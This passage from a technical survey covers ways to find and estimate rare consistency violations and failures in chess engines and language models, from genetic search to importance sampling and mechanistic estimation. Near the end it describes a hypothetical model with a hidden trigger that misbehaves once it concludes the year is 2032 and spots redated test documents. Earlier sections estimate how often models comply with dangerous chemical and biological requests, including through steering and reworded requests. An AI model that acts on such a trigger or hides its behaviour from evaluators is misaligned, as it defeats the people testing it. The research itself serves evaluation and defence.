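For the first three rules, the researchers took 400,000 positions from master-level games. The fourth rule requires positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 random boards with four pieces on each side. For each board, they recorded the largest change in score over seven rotations and reflections. The table gives the share of checks in which the score changed by more than each amount.

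| Rule | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | < 0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Large violations are rare, but some are serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%.

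Some of the smallest violations of the recommended-move rule may not be mistakes. Uncertainty about the result shrinks as a game goes on, so the score can legitimately change by roughly 1/N when N half-moves remain. With 20 half-moves left, that is about 0.05.

For a 95% chance of finding a score change above 0.25, an evaluator needs about 500 boards under the transformation rule but about 30,000 positions under the mirroring rule. In 400,000 checks, mirroring never changed the score by more than 0.75, so the rate of such changes is probably below one in 130,000.

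Engines of equal strength can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues adjusted two versions of Stockfish, another leading engine, to play about as well as Leela. One scored positions with a neural network and searched 81,000 nodes, while the other used a formula designed by human experts and searched about 4.1 million. Recommended moves changed the score by more than 0.25 in 5.1% of checks for the first version and 1.6% for the second. When they cut the second version's search to 81,000 nodes, it was no longer more consistent than the first. This is some evidence that search length matters more for consistency than the quality of the scoring method.

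### What a stronger engine costs to test

Fluri and colleagues then repeated the recommended-move test on Leela with searches of different lengths.

| Nodes | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

When the search grew eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, violations became only 3 to 6.6 times rarer. The decline is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the violation rate is roughly proportional to N^(−b) for a search of N nodes. The exponent b is about 0.53 (ln 3/ln 8) for changes above 0.05 and about 0.91 (ln 6.6/ln 8) for changes above 0.25.

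Doubling the search therefore multiplies the number of checks needed by 2^b, which is between 1.4 and 1.9. Each check also takes twice as much computation, so the total computation needed to find a violation grows in proportion to N^(1+b). With eight times the search, finding one violation takes between 8 × 3 = 24 and 8 × 6.6 ≈ 53 times as much computation. If finding one takes a week at 400 nodes, it takes between five and a half months and a year at 3,200.

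The upper figure is less certain than the lower one because it depends on rates of 0.2% and 0.03%, which have only one significant digit. Changes above 0.5 were too rare at 3,200 nodes to give a reliable exponent, so an evaluator interested in them has to extrapolate from smaller changes.

### Letting earlier answers guide the search

Random sampling makes no use of what earlier checks revealed. Fluri and colleagues compared it with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the most promising candidates and produces new ones from them. It works as follows:

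1. Generate 1,000 random boards without pawns.
2. Score each board by how much Leela's evaluation changes when the board turns through 180°.
3. Select boards with high scores, exchange pieces between pairs of them, and make small random changes, such as moving a piece to a neighbouring square.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 20 generations, then start again with new random boards.

The algorithm needs only Leela's evaluations, so it also works on a black-box model. Each method examined 50,000 boards with a search of 1,600 nodes.

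| Method | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Genetic, first run | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| Genetic, second run | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Genetic, third run | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

In its first run, the genetic algorithm found nine times as many changes above 0.75 as random search, but only 60% as many above 0.05. The ninefold figure is imprecise because random search found only about five changes above 0.75, or 0.01% of 50,000 boards. The second run found about 20 times as many as random search, and the third about eight times as many.

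These counts probably overstate the number of separate faults. Twenty generations of 1,000 boards use 20,000 of the 50,000, so a run may include only two or three fresh starts, and many of the violations could be close variants of each other. This doesn't matter to someone who wants a single example of a severe mistake, but it does to someone who wants to know how often such mistakes occur, because the algorithm is designed to oversample them.

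An evaluator who can see inside a model may be able to guide the search more directly. Fluri and colleagues used a language model trained to predict whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Each case is a list of facts, and the model gives each fact a weight that indicates its importance. In 500 cases, they had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase one fact, then checked by hand that the meaning had not changed.

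Paraphrasing a random fact rarely flipped the prediction, and only if it was already close to 50%. Paraphrasing the fact with the greatest weight flipped half of the predictions that there was no violation, and 7% of the predictions that there was one. Without access to the weights, an evaluator could look for the important fact by leaving out one fact at a time, which would take one query per fact. In a case with 20 facts, this search would be worthwhile only if it made flips much more than ten times as common.

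### Forecasting tests in 2023 and 2024

Violations were so common in early tests of language models that finding them didn't require a guided search. Besides the date rule, Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on three rules about probabilities. They counted a violation as strong if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which for the negation and paraphrase rules means a gap of more than 20 percentage points.

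| Rule | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A). GPT-4 did better than its predecessor on only five more of the 51 sets, which could easily be chance, but it clearly improved on the other rules. The researchers asked the same question four times and found that random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations.

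They also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to write down the opposite question and answer both. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The rise is small enough to be chance, but the improvement on negation showed no sign of carrying over to paraphrases.

Two of the three researchers continued this work with others in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which covers ten rules. The earlier measure treated every ten-point gap alike, so a model that gave an event and its negation probabilities of 50% and 60% scored the same as one that gave them 89% and 1%, although the second model may be badly wrong about an unlikely event. The newer paper therefore measures a violation by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the model's answers.

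The bets take place in a market that starts at the model's probabilities. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Suppose the model gives an event probability p and its negation probability q. The trader moves the two prices to p′ and 1 − p′, choosing p′ so that the total profit is the same whatever happens. This guaranteed profit is

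V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The profit is zero when p + q = 1. For answers of 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, the study's threshold for a violation, and for 89% and 1% it is about 0.057. The same method gives a profit for each of the other rules, so an evaluator can compare and add up violations of different kinds.

To build the test, the researchers collected questions from prediction markets and generated others from news articles. A language model combined them into related sets, and further queries filtered out sets that lacked the intended logical relation. Each forecaster then answered every question separately. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, violated the negation rule in 58% of the sets based on market questions and the paraphrase rule in 56%. In 27% of the sets where one event implied another, it gave the broader event too low a probability.

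More consistent models tended to be more accurate, but this depended on the rule. For a rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation between violations and forecasting error was 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, respectively.

The researchers also built a forecaster that generates and answers related questions, then replaces its answers with the prices the trader would choose. This correction made the forecaster more consistent on the rules it used, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy. An evaluator should therefore keep some rules secret, because a developer who knows all of them could reduce the measured violation rate without making the model more consistent in general.

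### Stronger language models in 2025 and 2026

Later studies do not show a general fall in violation rates. They use different rules, questions and measures, so comparisons between them are rough. The closest comparison comes from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which applied the same ten rules to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after training it to forecast. The table shows the average guaranteed profit for six of the rules. o1-mini has two figures, one for the market questions and one for the news questions.

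| Rule | o1-mini | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.07, 0.08 | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| Paraphrase | 0.07, 0.06 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| One event implies another | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Both of two events | 0.02, 0.03 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Conditional probability | 0.04, 0.07 | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| Total probability | 0.04, 0.05 | 0.041 | 0.034 |

Qwen3-8B did better than o1-mini on the first four rules, but no better than o1-mini's lower figure on the last two. However, it was tested on questions about events up to 2028, which may have been easier to answer consistently. Training reduced violations of nine rules but increased violations of the negation rule by 46%.

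A much stronger forecaster still has trouble with negation. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. The squared error for an event and its negation averaged 0.047, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. When three or more outcomes covered every possibility, their total typically missed 100% by about 47 points. Violations averaged only about two points for nested questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% or at least 5%.

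Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 reduced violations of the nested rule by 53% and of the rules about totals by 42%, so a large part of its inconsistency was random. This is not true of every model. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers on all five runs to 95% of their questions about stock returns, and that averaging helped only a little.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models in that study, which included Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family. Even so, making its answers coherent required changing at least one of them by 0.1 percentage points or more in 48 of 100 cases, by half a point or more in 15, and by a full point or more in six. As with Leela, larger violations were much rarer. The models' forecasting errors differed by only about 10%, far less than their incoherence did, although the more accurate models were usually more coherent.

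Models are similarly uneven on questions with definite answers. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote five versions of each of 350 logic questions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it answered all five versions correctly for only 60.3% of the questions. Passive wording caused few errors, while double negation caused more, as did replacing "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

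More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 85.4% but left the larger GPT-5.4 at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on questions with nested negations, but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some" because it wrongly answered "cannot be determined" 119 times. Some of that fall reflects lower accuracy rather than inconsistency, since a model that gives the same wrong answer to all five versions of a question also fails this test.

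Larger models are not always more consistent either. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tests whether models give a broad claim at least as much probability as a specific fact that implies it. In three model families, larger models often did worse on this test than smaller ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that larger models were often less consistent from one run to the next, and that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases.

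The most favourable result is in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), where most models scored very well on consistency among the possible outcomes of a single event. This may be easier when the outcomes are presented together. High consistency can also come from overconfidence. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), which experimented with small models, a model with 7 billion parameters had almost no measured incoherence on some tests but was nearly certain of most of its answers.

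Violations of simple rules about implication and order have probably become smaller. Violations involving negation, conditional probabilities and totals over several separate answers remain common enough that a few dozen random checks will usually find one. The query budget becomes a problem when searching for large violations in otherwise consistent models, where it helps to know what makes a model less consistent.

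Andrews and Sarkar found two conditions that increase incoherence. Adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability is around 70%, could increase it tenfold. Incoherence also rose when the questions were more closely linked logically, even with the number of questions held fixed. An evaluator can use both findings without access to the model's internals. Dragonevskiy trained a second model to look for profitable bets against the model being tested, and this method found inconsistencies without a list of rules to check.

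### Skipping queries that cannot reveal a violation

An evaluator can also save queries by stopping a check as soon as its result is certain. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) presents LAZ, a tool that does this automatically. Before each query, LAZ works out the range of results that the remaining answers could produce. If the model would pass on every result in that range, or fail on every one, LAZ skips the remaining queries.

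One example is a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. Starting higher gives it more time, so it should land successfully at least as often. Each check makes ten attempts from the original height and ten from the greater height, alternating between them. Suppose that after 15 attempts the program has succeeded six times from the original height and twice from the greater one. Only three attempts remain from the greater height, so it can succeed at most five times there. The violation is already certain, so LAZ skips the last five attempts.

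The order of the queries matters too, because the first ones are the hardest to skip. LAZ tries the possible orders on about a tenth of the tests and uses the fastest one for the rest. On 32 rules for seven models, it found the same number of violations as an earlier tool that made every query. It ran a median of 33% more tests per second, and up to 60% more, although it was 2% slower on one rule. The average share of queries it skipped ranged from 4% for a walking robot to 47% for a model that reads handwritten digits.

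The same idea would have shortened Fluri and colleagues' bail test, which used five milder and five harsher versions of each suspect's record. If the model denies bail on the original record, no decision on a milder record can conflict with that, so the evaluator needs to query only the five harsher ones. If the model grants bail, only the five milder records matter. With yes-or-no decisions, this reduces the test from 17,160 queries to 9,360 and still identifies every suspect with a violation.

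For a forecast, the evaluator can skip the later date if the model gives the earlier one 0%. If only reversals of more than five points count, the evaluator can skip it after any answer up to 5%. But a check of two answers needs at least one query, so skipping saves at most half the queries.

### Choosing queries by Fourier coefficients

Sometimes an evaluator wants to know how often a model breaks a rule and doesn't need examples. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, estimate such rates from a model's Fourier coefficients, which measure how closely it agrees with each linear function. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no decisions based on n yes-or-no features, and the rule is that small random changes to a record should not change the decision. If every record is equally likely and each feature changes independently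 with probability (1 − ρ)/2, the violation rate is

1/2 − 1/2 · Σ ρ^|S| f̂(S)²,

where f̂(S) is the coefficient for the set of features S, and |S| is the number of features in it. A few large coefficients may determine most of this sum.

There are 2ⁿ coefficients, too many to estimate separately. The auditor finds the large ones with a method that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989. The method starts with all sets of features in one group, whose squared coefficients total 1. It then splits the group into sets that include the first feature and sets that don't, estimates the total of the squared coefficients in each half, and discards a half if its total is too small. It splits the remaining groups on the second feature, and so on. If the cut-off is 0.01, at most 100 groups can have totals above it at any stage, whatever the number of features.

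The auditor estimates a group's total by comparing the model's answers to pairs of records. The two records in each pair have the same values for the features the auditor has not yet considered and independent random values for the rest. A log of random records would rarely contain such pairs, so the auditor must be able to choose the queries.

Ajarra and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed to estimate this kind of violation rate within ε grows roughly as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for the usual bound on random sampling. In one experiment, their method reduced the average error from 0.333 to 0.078. They also estimated the difference in approval rates between two groups, for which their bound is still about 1/ε². For this task, the error fell from 0.077 to 0.006 for a simple model of criminal records, but only from 0.127 to 0.120 for a more complex model of drug use.

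For very rare violations, the advantage disappears. Distinguishing a violation rate of one in a million from zero requires an error ε below one in a million, so 1/ε queries means at least a million. About three million random checks would find a violation. Examining the large coefficients would not reveal the violations either, because changing one answer in a million changes each coefficient by at most two in a million.

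### What guided search needs from a model

These reductions in queries are consistent with the proof that adaptive queries do no better than random ones when violations follow no pattern. Skipping queries reduces the number of queries per check, but not the number of checks. For a rule that compares two answers and has a violation rate of one in a million, it can at best reduce the total from six million queries to three million. The Fourier method estimates an average and does not look for individual violations.

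The genetic algorithm reduces the number of checks by using a pattern in Leela's mistakes. About 15% of random boards show a score change of more than 0.05, and small alterations to those boards sometimes lead to larger changes. If a hash function scattered the violations and the model were perfectly consistent everywhere else, every board would show no change until the algorithm happened to hit a violation, so it would have no basis for choosing which boards to alter. Yes-or-no answers cause a similar problem because they hide the small inconsistencies that could lead to a large one.

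In the first run, the genetic algorithm made Leela's largest errors nine times as common. If it did the same for violations that occur at a rate of one in a million, the number of checks needed would fall from three million to about 330,000. That would slightly more than offset the extra checks needed after an eightfold increase in Leela's search. But each further increase in Leela's search would make violations rarer, and the genetic algorithm would have to become more effective to keep the number of checks from rising.

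It might, because small violations disappear more slowly than large ones. In the recommended-move test, Leela at 400 nodes had about 100 changes above 0.05 for every change above 0.25, and at 3,200 nodes it had more than 200. A search for violations in a stronger engine therefore still has many starting points, but they help only if they are close to the large violations.

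## Estimating violation rates too low to observe

If 10,000 random checks find no violations, the violation rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, but it could still be one in 100,000, one in a billion or zero. To estimate the rate, an evaluator also needs information about how close the model came to a violation, which inputs are likely to cause one, or how the model computes its answers. Using any of this information requires an assumption that random sampling does not.

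### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model that refuses a dangerous request usually has some small probability of complying if asked again. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the request's elicitation probability. Two requests may both fail in an ordinary test, although one would succeed once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. The first is a near miss. Jones and colleagues use the nearest misses in a small test to forecast the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of queries, which they call the worst-query risk:

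1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share S of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to find the score that about one query in n will exceed.

Since ln(1/n) = −ln n, the last step gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and so p(n) = exp(−e^(−ψ(n))).

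The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Under the formula, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one query in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 3/4. Two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 queries, bring it to 3.89, so the forecast worst-query risk is about 2%.

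The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the maximum approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, and the logarithm of S is then nearly linear for high scores. But two other limiting distributions are possible, and Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, so the case for it is mainly empirical.

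They tested it with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have missed by more than a factor of 1,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale.

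The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but in a related experiment they grew with the length of the forecast. Jones and colleagues also note that a fit to ten scores depends heavily on which queries are in the test, and that a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. They assume throughout that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution.

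The method saves less work when the evaluator cannot read probabilities directly from the model. Estimating the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 queries from 100 sampled answers each takes 100,000 answers, which is more than the 90,000 needed to send every query once. In a smaller experiment that estimated probabilities by sampling, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

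### Near misses in consistency tests

For a forecasting model with random answers, each pair of dates has its own probability of producing a reversal of, say, more than 20 percentage points. An evaluator can treat this probability as an elicitation probability. If the answers are fixed, the evaluator can use the size of each contradiction instead.

Fluri and colleagues' results for the chess engine Leela provide a check on this idea. At 400 nodes, playing the recommended move changed Leela's score by more than 0.1 in 2.6% of checks and by more than 0.25 in 0.2%. A straight line through these two points on a log-log plot, which makes the share proportional to the size of the change raised to the power −2.8, predicts changes above 0.5 in 0.03% of checks and above 0.75 in 0.009%. The observed shares were 0.03% and 0.01%. A test of 5,000 positions would include about ten changes above 0.25 but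 probably none above 0.75, so here extrapolation could have estimated a rate that the test was too small to observe.

The result depends on the scale. If we plot the logarithm of the share against the size itself, the predictions for 0.5 and 0.75 are about 10 and 250 times too low, respectively. A small test can't show for certain which scale is right. Even the better scale is doubtful in one case. Under the mirroring rule, it predicts about four changes above 0.75 in 400,000 checks, but there were none. Rounding in the published figures could explain much of the difference.

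Near misses must also have the same cause as the violations. Under the date rule, a model's answers of 30% for 2035 and 30.1% for 2040 barely avoid a contradiction, but they may be sensible for an event that will happen soon or not at all. Many such pairs would not mean that large reversals are likely.

### Sampling where violations are common

Importance sampling requires a good guess about where the violations are, but not near misses. The evaluator draws checks from a distribution that favours suspicious inputs, then weights each violation to correct for the oversampling.

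Let p(x) be the probability that an ordinary random check selects x, and let v(x) be 1 if x is a violation and 0 otherwise. The violation rate ε is the sum of p(x)v(x) over all x. For any other distribution q that can select every violation p can select, multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

ε = Σ p(x)v(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · v(x).

The right-hand side is an average under q. The evaluator can therefore draw m checks from q and estimate ε by

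(1/m) Σ v(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals ε on average over many repetitions of the test.

Suppose one check in 10,000 concerns an election more than 50 years away, and the forecasting model contradicts itself on 1% of these and nowhere else. The overall violation rate is one in a million. The evaluator suspects that distant elections cause violations, so she runs 10,000 checks and draws half of them from that group. She will find about 50 violations in those 5,000 checks. Each violation has weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 14%. Random sampling would need about 50 million checks for the same precision.

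Suppose the model also has unsuspected violations elsewhere, at a rate of nine in a million, which brings the true total to ten in a million. The 5,000 checks outside distant elections have only a 4.4% chance of finding any of them. Otherwise, the estimate is still about one in a million, with an apparent standard error of 14%. If a check does find one, that violation has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate by 200 in a million. These rare large overestimates balance the usual underestimates, so the method remains unbiased, but an evaluator who runs it once will probably get an answer ten times too low. If all the checks come from distant elections, the evaluator can never find the other violations, and adding checks reduces the standard error without correcting the estimate.

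The ideal q selects only violations, in proportion to p. Every draw then has weight ε, so a single draw gives the exact rate. Evaluators would need to know all the violations to construct this q, so they try to approximate it.

When the evaluator chooses the questions, both p and q are known, so query access is enough for importance sampling. A genetic search like the one for Leela can't serve as the sampler, since nobody knows the probability with which it produces each board. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) note that any method of searching for failures can become an importance sampler if one can calculate these probabilities. They adapted one such method, which finds prompts that defeat a model's safety training.

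### Using an unsafe copy of the model

The same idea works for rare answers to a fixed question. Here, p is the model's own distribution of answers, and q has to be another model that gives the rare answers more often. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make such a model by activation steering in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They average the model's internal activations separately over safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of the difference between the averages to its activations as it writes. To keep the steered model close to the original, they can mix the two models' next-token probabilities or switch to the original after the first few tokens. Mixing also guarantees that the steered model can produce anything the original can.

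They tried this on 313 harmful requests and five open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 randomly sampled answers. Importance sampling matched the rates from these random answers with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, although 500 ordinary answers would have only about a 5% chance of including such an event.

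Rewording one request to the model Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The first figure is too small to check by repeated sampling, and it may be too low if the steered copy rarely produced the kinds of harmful answer the original model would give. Either way, an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate over all the wordings users choose.

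Angell and colleagues therefore also used their estimates as the elicitation probabilities in a forecast. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict how likely the highest elicitation probability among the rest was to exceed various thresholds, and their predictions were accurate. The split was random, so both parts probably included rewordings of the same requests, which would have made the task easier than forecasting for new requests.

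### Estimating a probability from the model's internals

Importance sampling gives a useful estimate only if it finds violations, but a probability can sometimes be estimated without finding any. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 apparently random bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but we can safely estimate that a random input does so with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶.

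"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" calls the general problem low probability estimation: given a model, a precisely defined distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, estimate how often the property holds when it is too rare to observe by sampling. A contradiction between two answers is such a property. The experiments used transformers with one, two or four layers, and the property was that a particular token was the model's first choice. The true probabilities, measured with about four billion samples, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use the equivalent of 65,536 runs of the model.

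One method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's final activations on each input into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real activations into about four billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. Sorting the parts avoids checking every combination. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. In Wu and Hilton's tests, it did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling that used gradients to guide the choice of inputs.

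Many of the estimates in that comparison were zero, which the scoring formula could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output using the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test with a formula that accepts zeros. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate their probabilities.

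Parulekar and Liu's method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with random activations and keeps those above a threshold for how close they are to producing the target token. It copies these and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the threshold, then repeats the process with a higher threshold. If a tenth survive each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million. The method was less biased than the older quadratic logit decomposition, which tended to overestimate and so scored better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Parulekar and Liu draw their activations from a fitted distribution, so some may not correspond to any real input, and they do not present the results as guaranteed bounds.

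### The matching sampling principle

Wu and Hilton's work came from the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI alignment. The center has since proposed a conjecture about how well such methods could work in general, called the matching sampling principle in *Competing with sampling*. Under this conjecture, if one can estimate a quantity by running a model on random inputs, one should be able to estimate it at least as well by reasoning about the model's structure, given a suitable explanation of that structure.

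In the formal version, a model with parameters θ takes a context c and an input x. For the forecasting model, c could be an event and x a pair of dates, with output M(c, x) equal to 1 for a violation. The conjecture is that for every θ there is an explanation π, not much longer than θ itself, from which an estimator G can achieve

E_c[(G(θ, π, c) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ (1/N) · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

in about the time it takes to run the model N times. The right-hand side is the average squared error from N random samples. Averaging over contexts prevents a trivial solution, because an explanation of a single number could just state the number. A short explanation has no room for a separate answer for every context.

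The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which has no formal definition yet. Roughly, it may assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones only if it identifies a reason. The Alignment Research Center expects a method that always matches sampling to do far better on highly structured models. For example, if a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, about three million samples are enough to estimate a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸. The estimator has to justify the independence by understanding the model, because if the three conditions always occur together, the true rate is one in a million and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

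An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. A second version of the conjecture therefore says that an algorithm observing the training process can build the explanation in about the time training takes. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk at a FAR.AI event, Hilton (2025) acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated the principle for realistic trained transformers.

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate between weighted sums and a fixed nonlinear function. The weights are random, and the inputs follow a bell curve. The method calculates how each layer changes the distribution of activations, without running any inputs through the network. It tracks the means, the covariances and some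 higher-order statistics that measure departures from a bell curve. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, this is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width.

In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Its error was under 30% for events with a probability of roughly one in 570,000. Sampling would need about six million runs to be as accurate, or about a thousand times as much computation.

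Depth makes the problem harder. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling at this width. Training is the larger obstacle, because it creates structure that the calculation ignores. Wu and colleagues think that estimates for trained networks will probably require access to the training history. They leave open how to make such estimates, and how to handle input distributions that one can sample but not write as a formula, such as users' questions.

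### When violations give no warning

The three approaches differ most when violations are isolated, so that the model behaves perfectly on all similar inputs.

| Approach | Access needed | Savings so far | Isolated violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from near misses | Answers with a measurable degree of violation | Forecasts for 10 to 900 times as many queries as in the test | No basis for a forecast |
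| Importance sampling | Queries, if the evaluator chooses the inputs; weights, for steered copies | 10 to 20 times fewer samples for language models | Estimate is nearly always zero |
| Calculation from weights | Weights, and probably the training history | About 1,000 times less computation for random networks | Possible in principle |

If a hash function scatters a model's violations and the model is otherwise perfectly consistent, there are no near misses to fit a line to. If the model also has some ordinary small inconsistencies, the evaluator can fit a line to those, but the resulting forecast is for those inconsistencies rather than the scattered violations. Importance sampling fails too, because the evaluator has no reason to favour one input over another and so still needs on the order of 1/ε queries.

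In a less artificial example from Hilton, a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, and it spots inconsistencies well enough to recognise documents that evaluators have redated. Evaluators may therefore never manage to write a convincing document from 2032. With access to the weights, however, they might only need to find three internal signals that each respond to a different clue to the year, and see that the model would misbehave if all three were active at once. If the signals are independent, evaluators could estimate the probability of failure without an example of it. They would measure how often each signal is active across a broad range of randomised documents and multiply the three probabilities.

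Someone still has to find those signals, and Hilton notes that a deliberately hidden trigger may be impossible to recognise efficiently from the weights alone, which is why the conjecture allows for an explanation from outside. Srivastava's white-box bound avoids this difficulty by assuming a probe that can already recognise trigger inputs. The developer is best placed to record an explanation during training, but an evaluator who suspects the developer of hiding violations would then have to trust the developer's account of where they are.

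## Correcting rare violations without finding them

An evaluator who relies on testing has to find a rare violation before anyone can fix it. The alternative is to put a wrapper around the model, a program that answers each question by querying the model several times and combining the results into an answer that obeys the rule. For some rules, the wrapper works better when violations are rarer.

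### Correcting a linear function

Consider again the lamp with n switches, whose correct answers form a linear function ℓ. Suppose a model f gives the wrong answer for a share ε of the settings. To answer a question about setting x, the wrapper does the following:

1. Draw a uniformly random setting r.
2. Query the model at x + r and at r.
3. Return f(x + r) − f(r). (Modulo 2, this is the same as adding them.)

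If both answers are right, the result is ℓ(x + r) − ℓ(r) = ℓ(x). Since r is uniformly random, x + r is too, whatever x is. Each answer is therefore wrong with probability ε, and at least one is wrong with probability at most 2ε.

This bound holds for every x, including the settings where the model's answer is wrong. As O'Donnell notes, passing the linearity test doesn't reveal which of the 2ⁿ linear functions the model is close to, but the wrapper can still compute that function's values. The subtraction also cancels any constant added to every answer. Bshouty and Haddad use this cancellation in their junta tester to read a hidden input from a function that may return either the input or its opposite.

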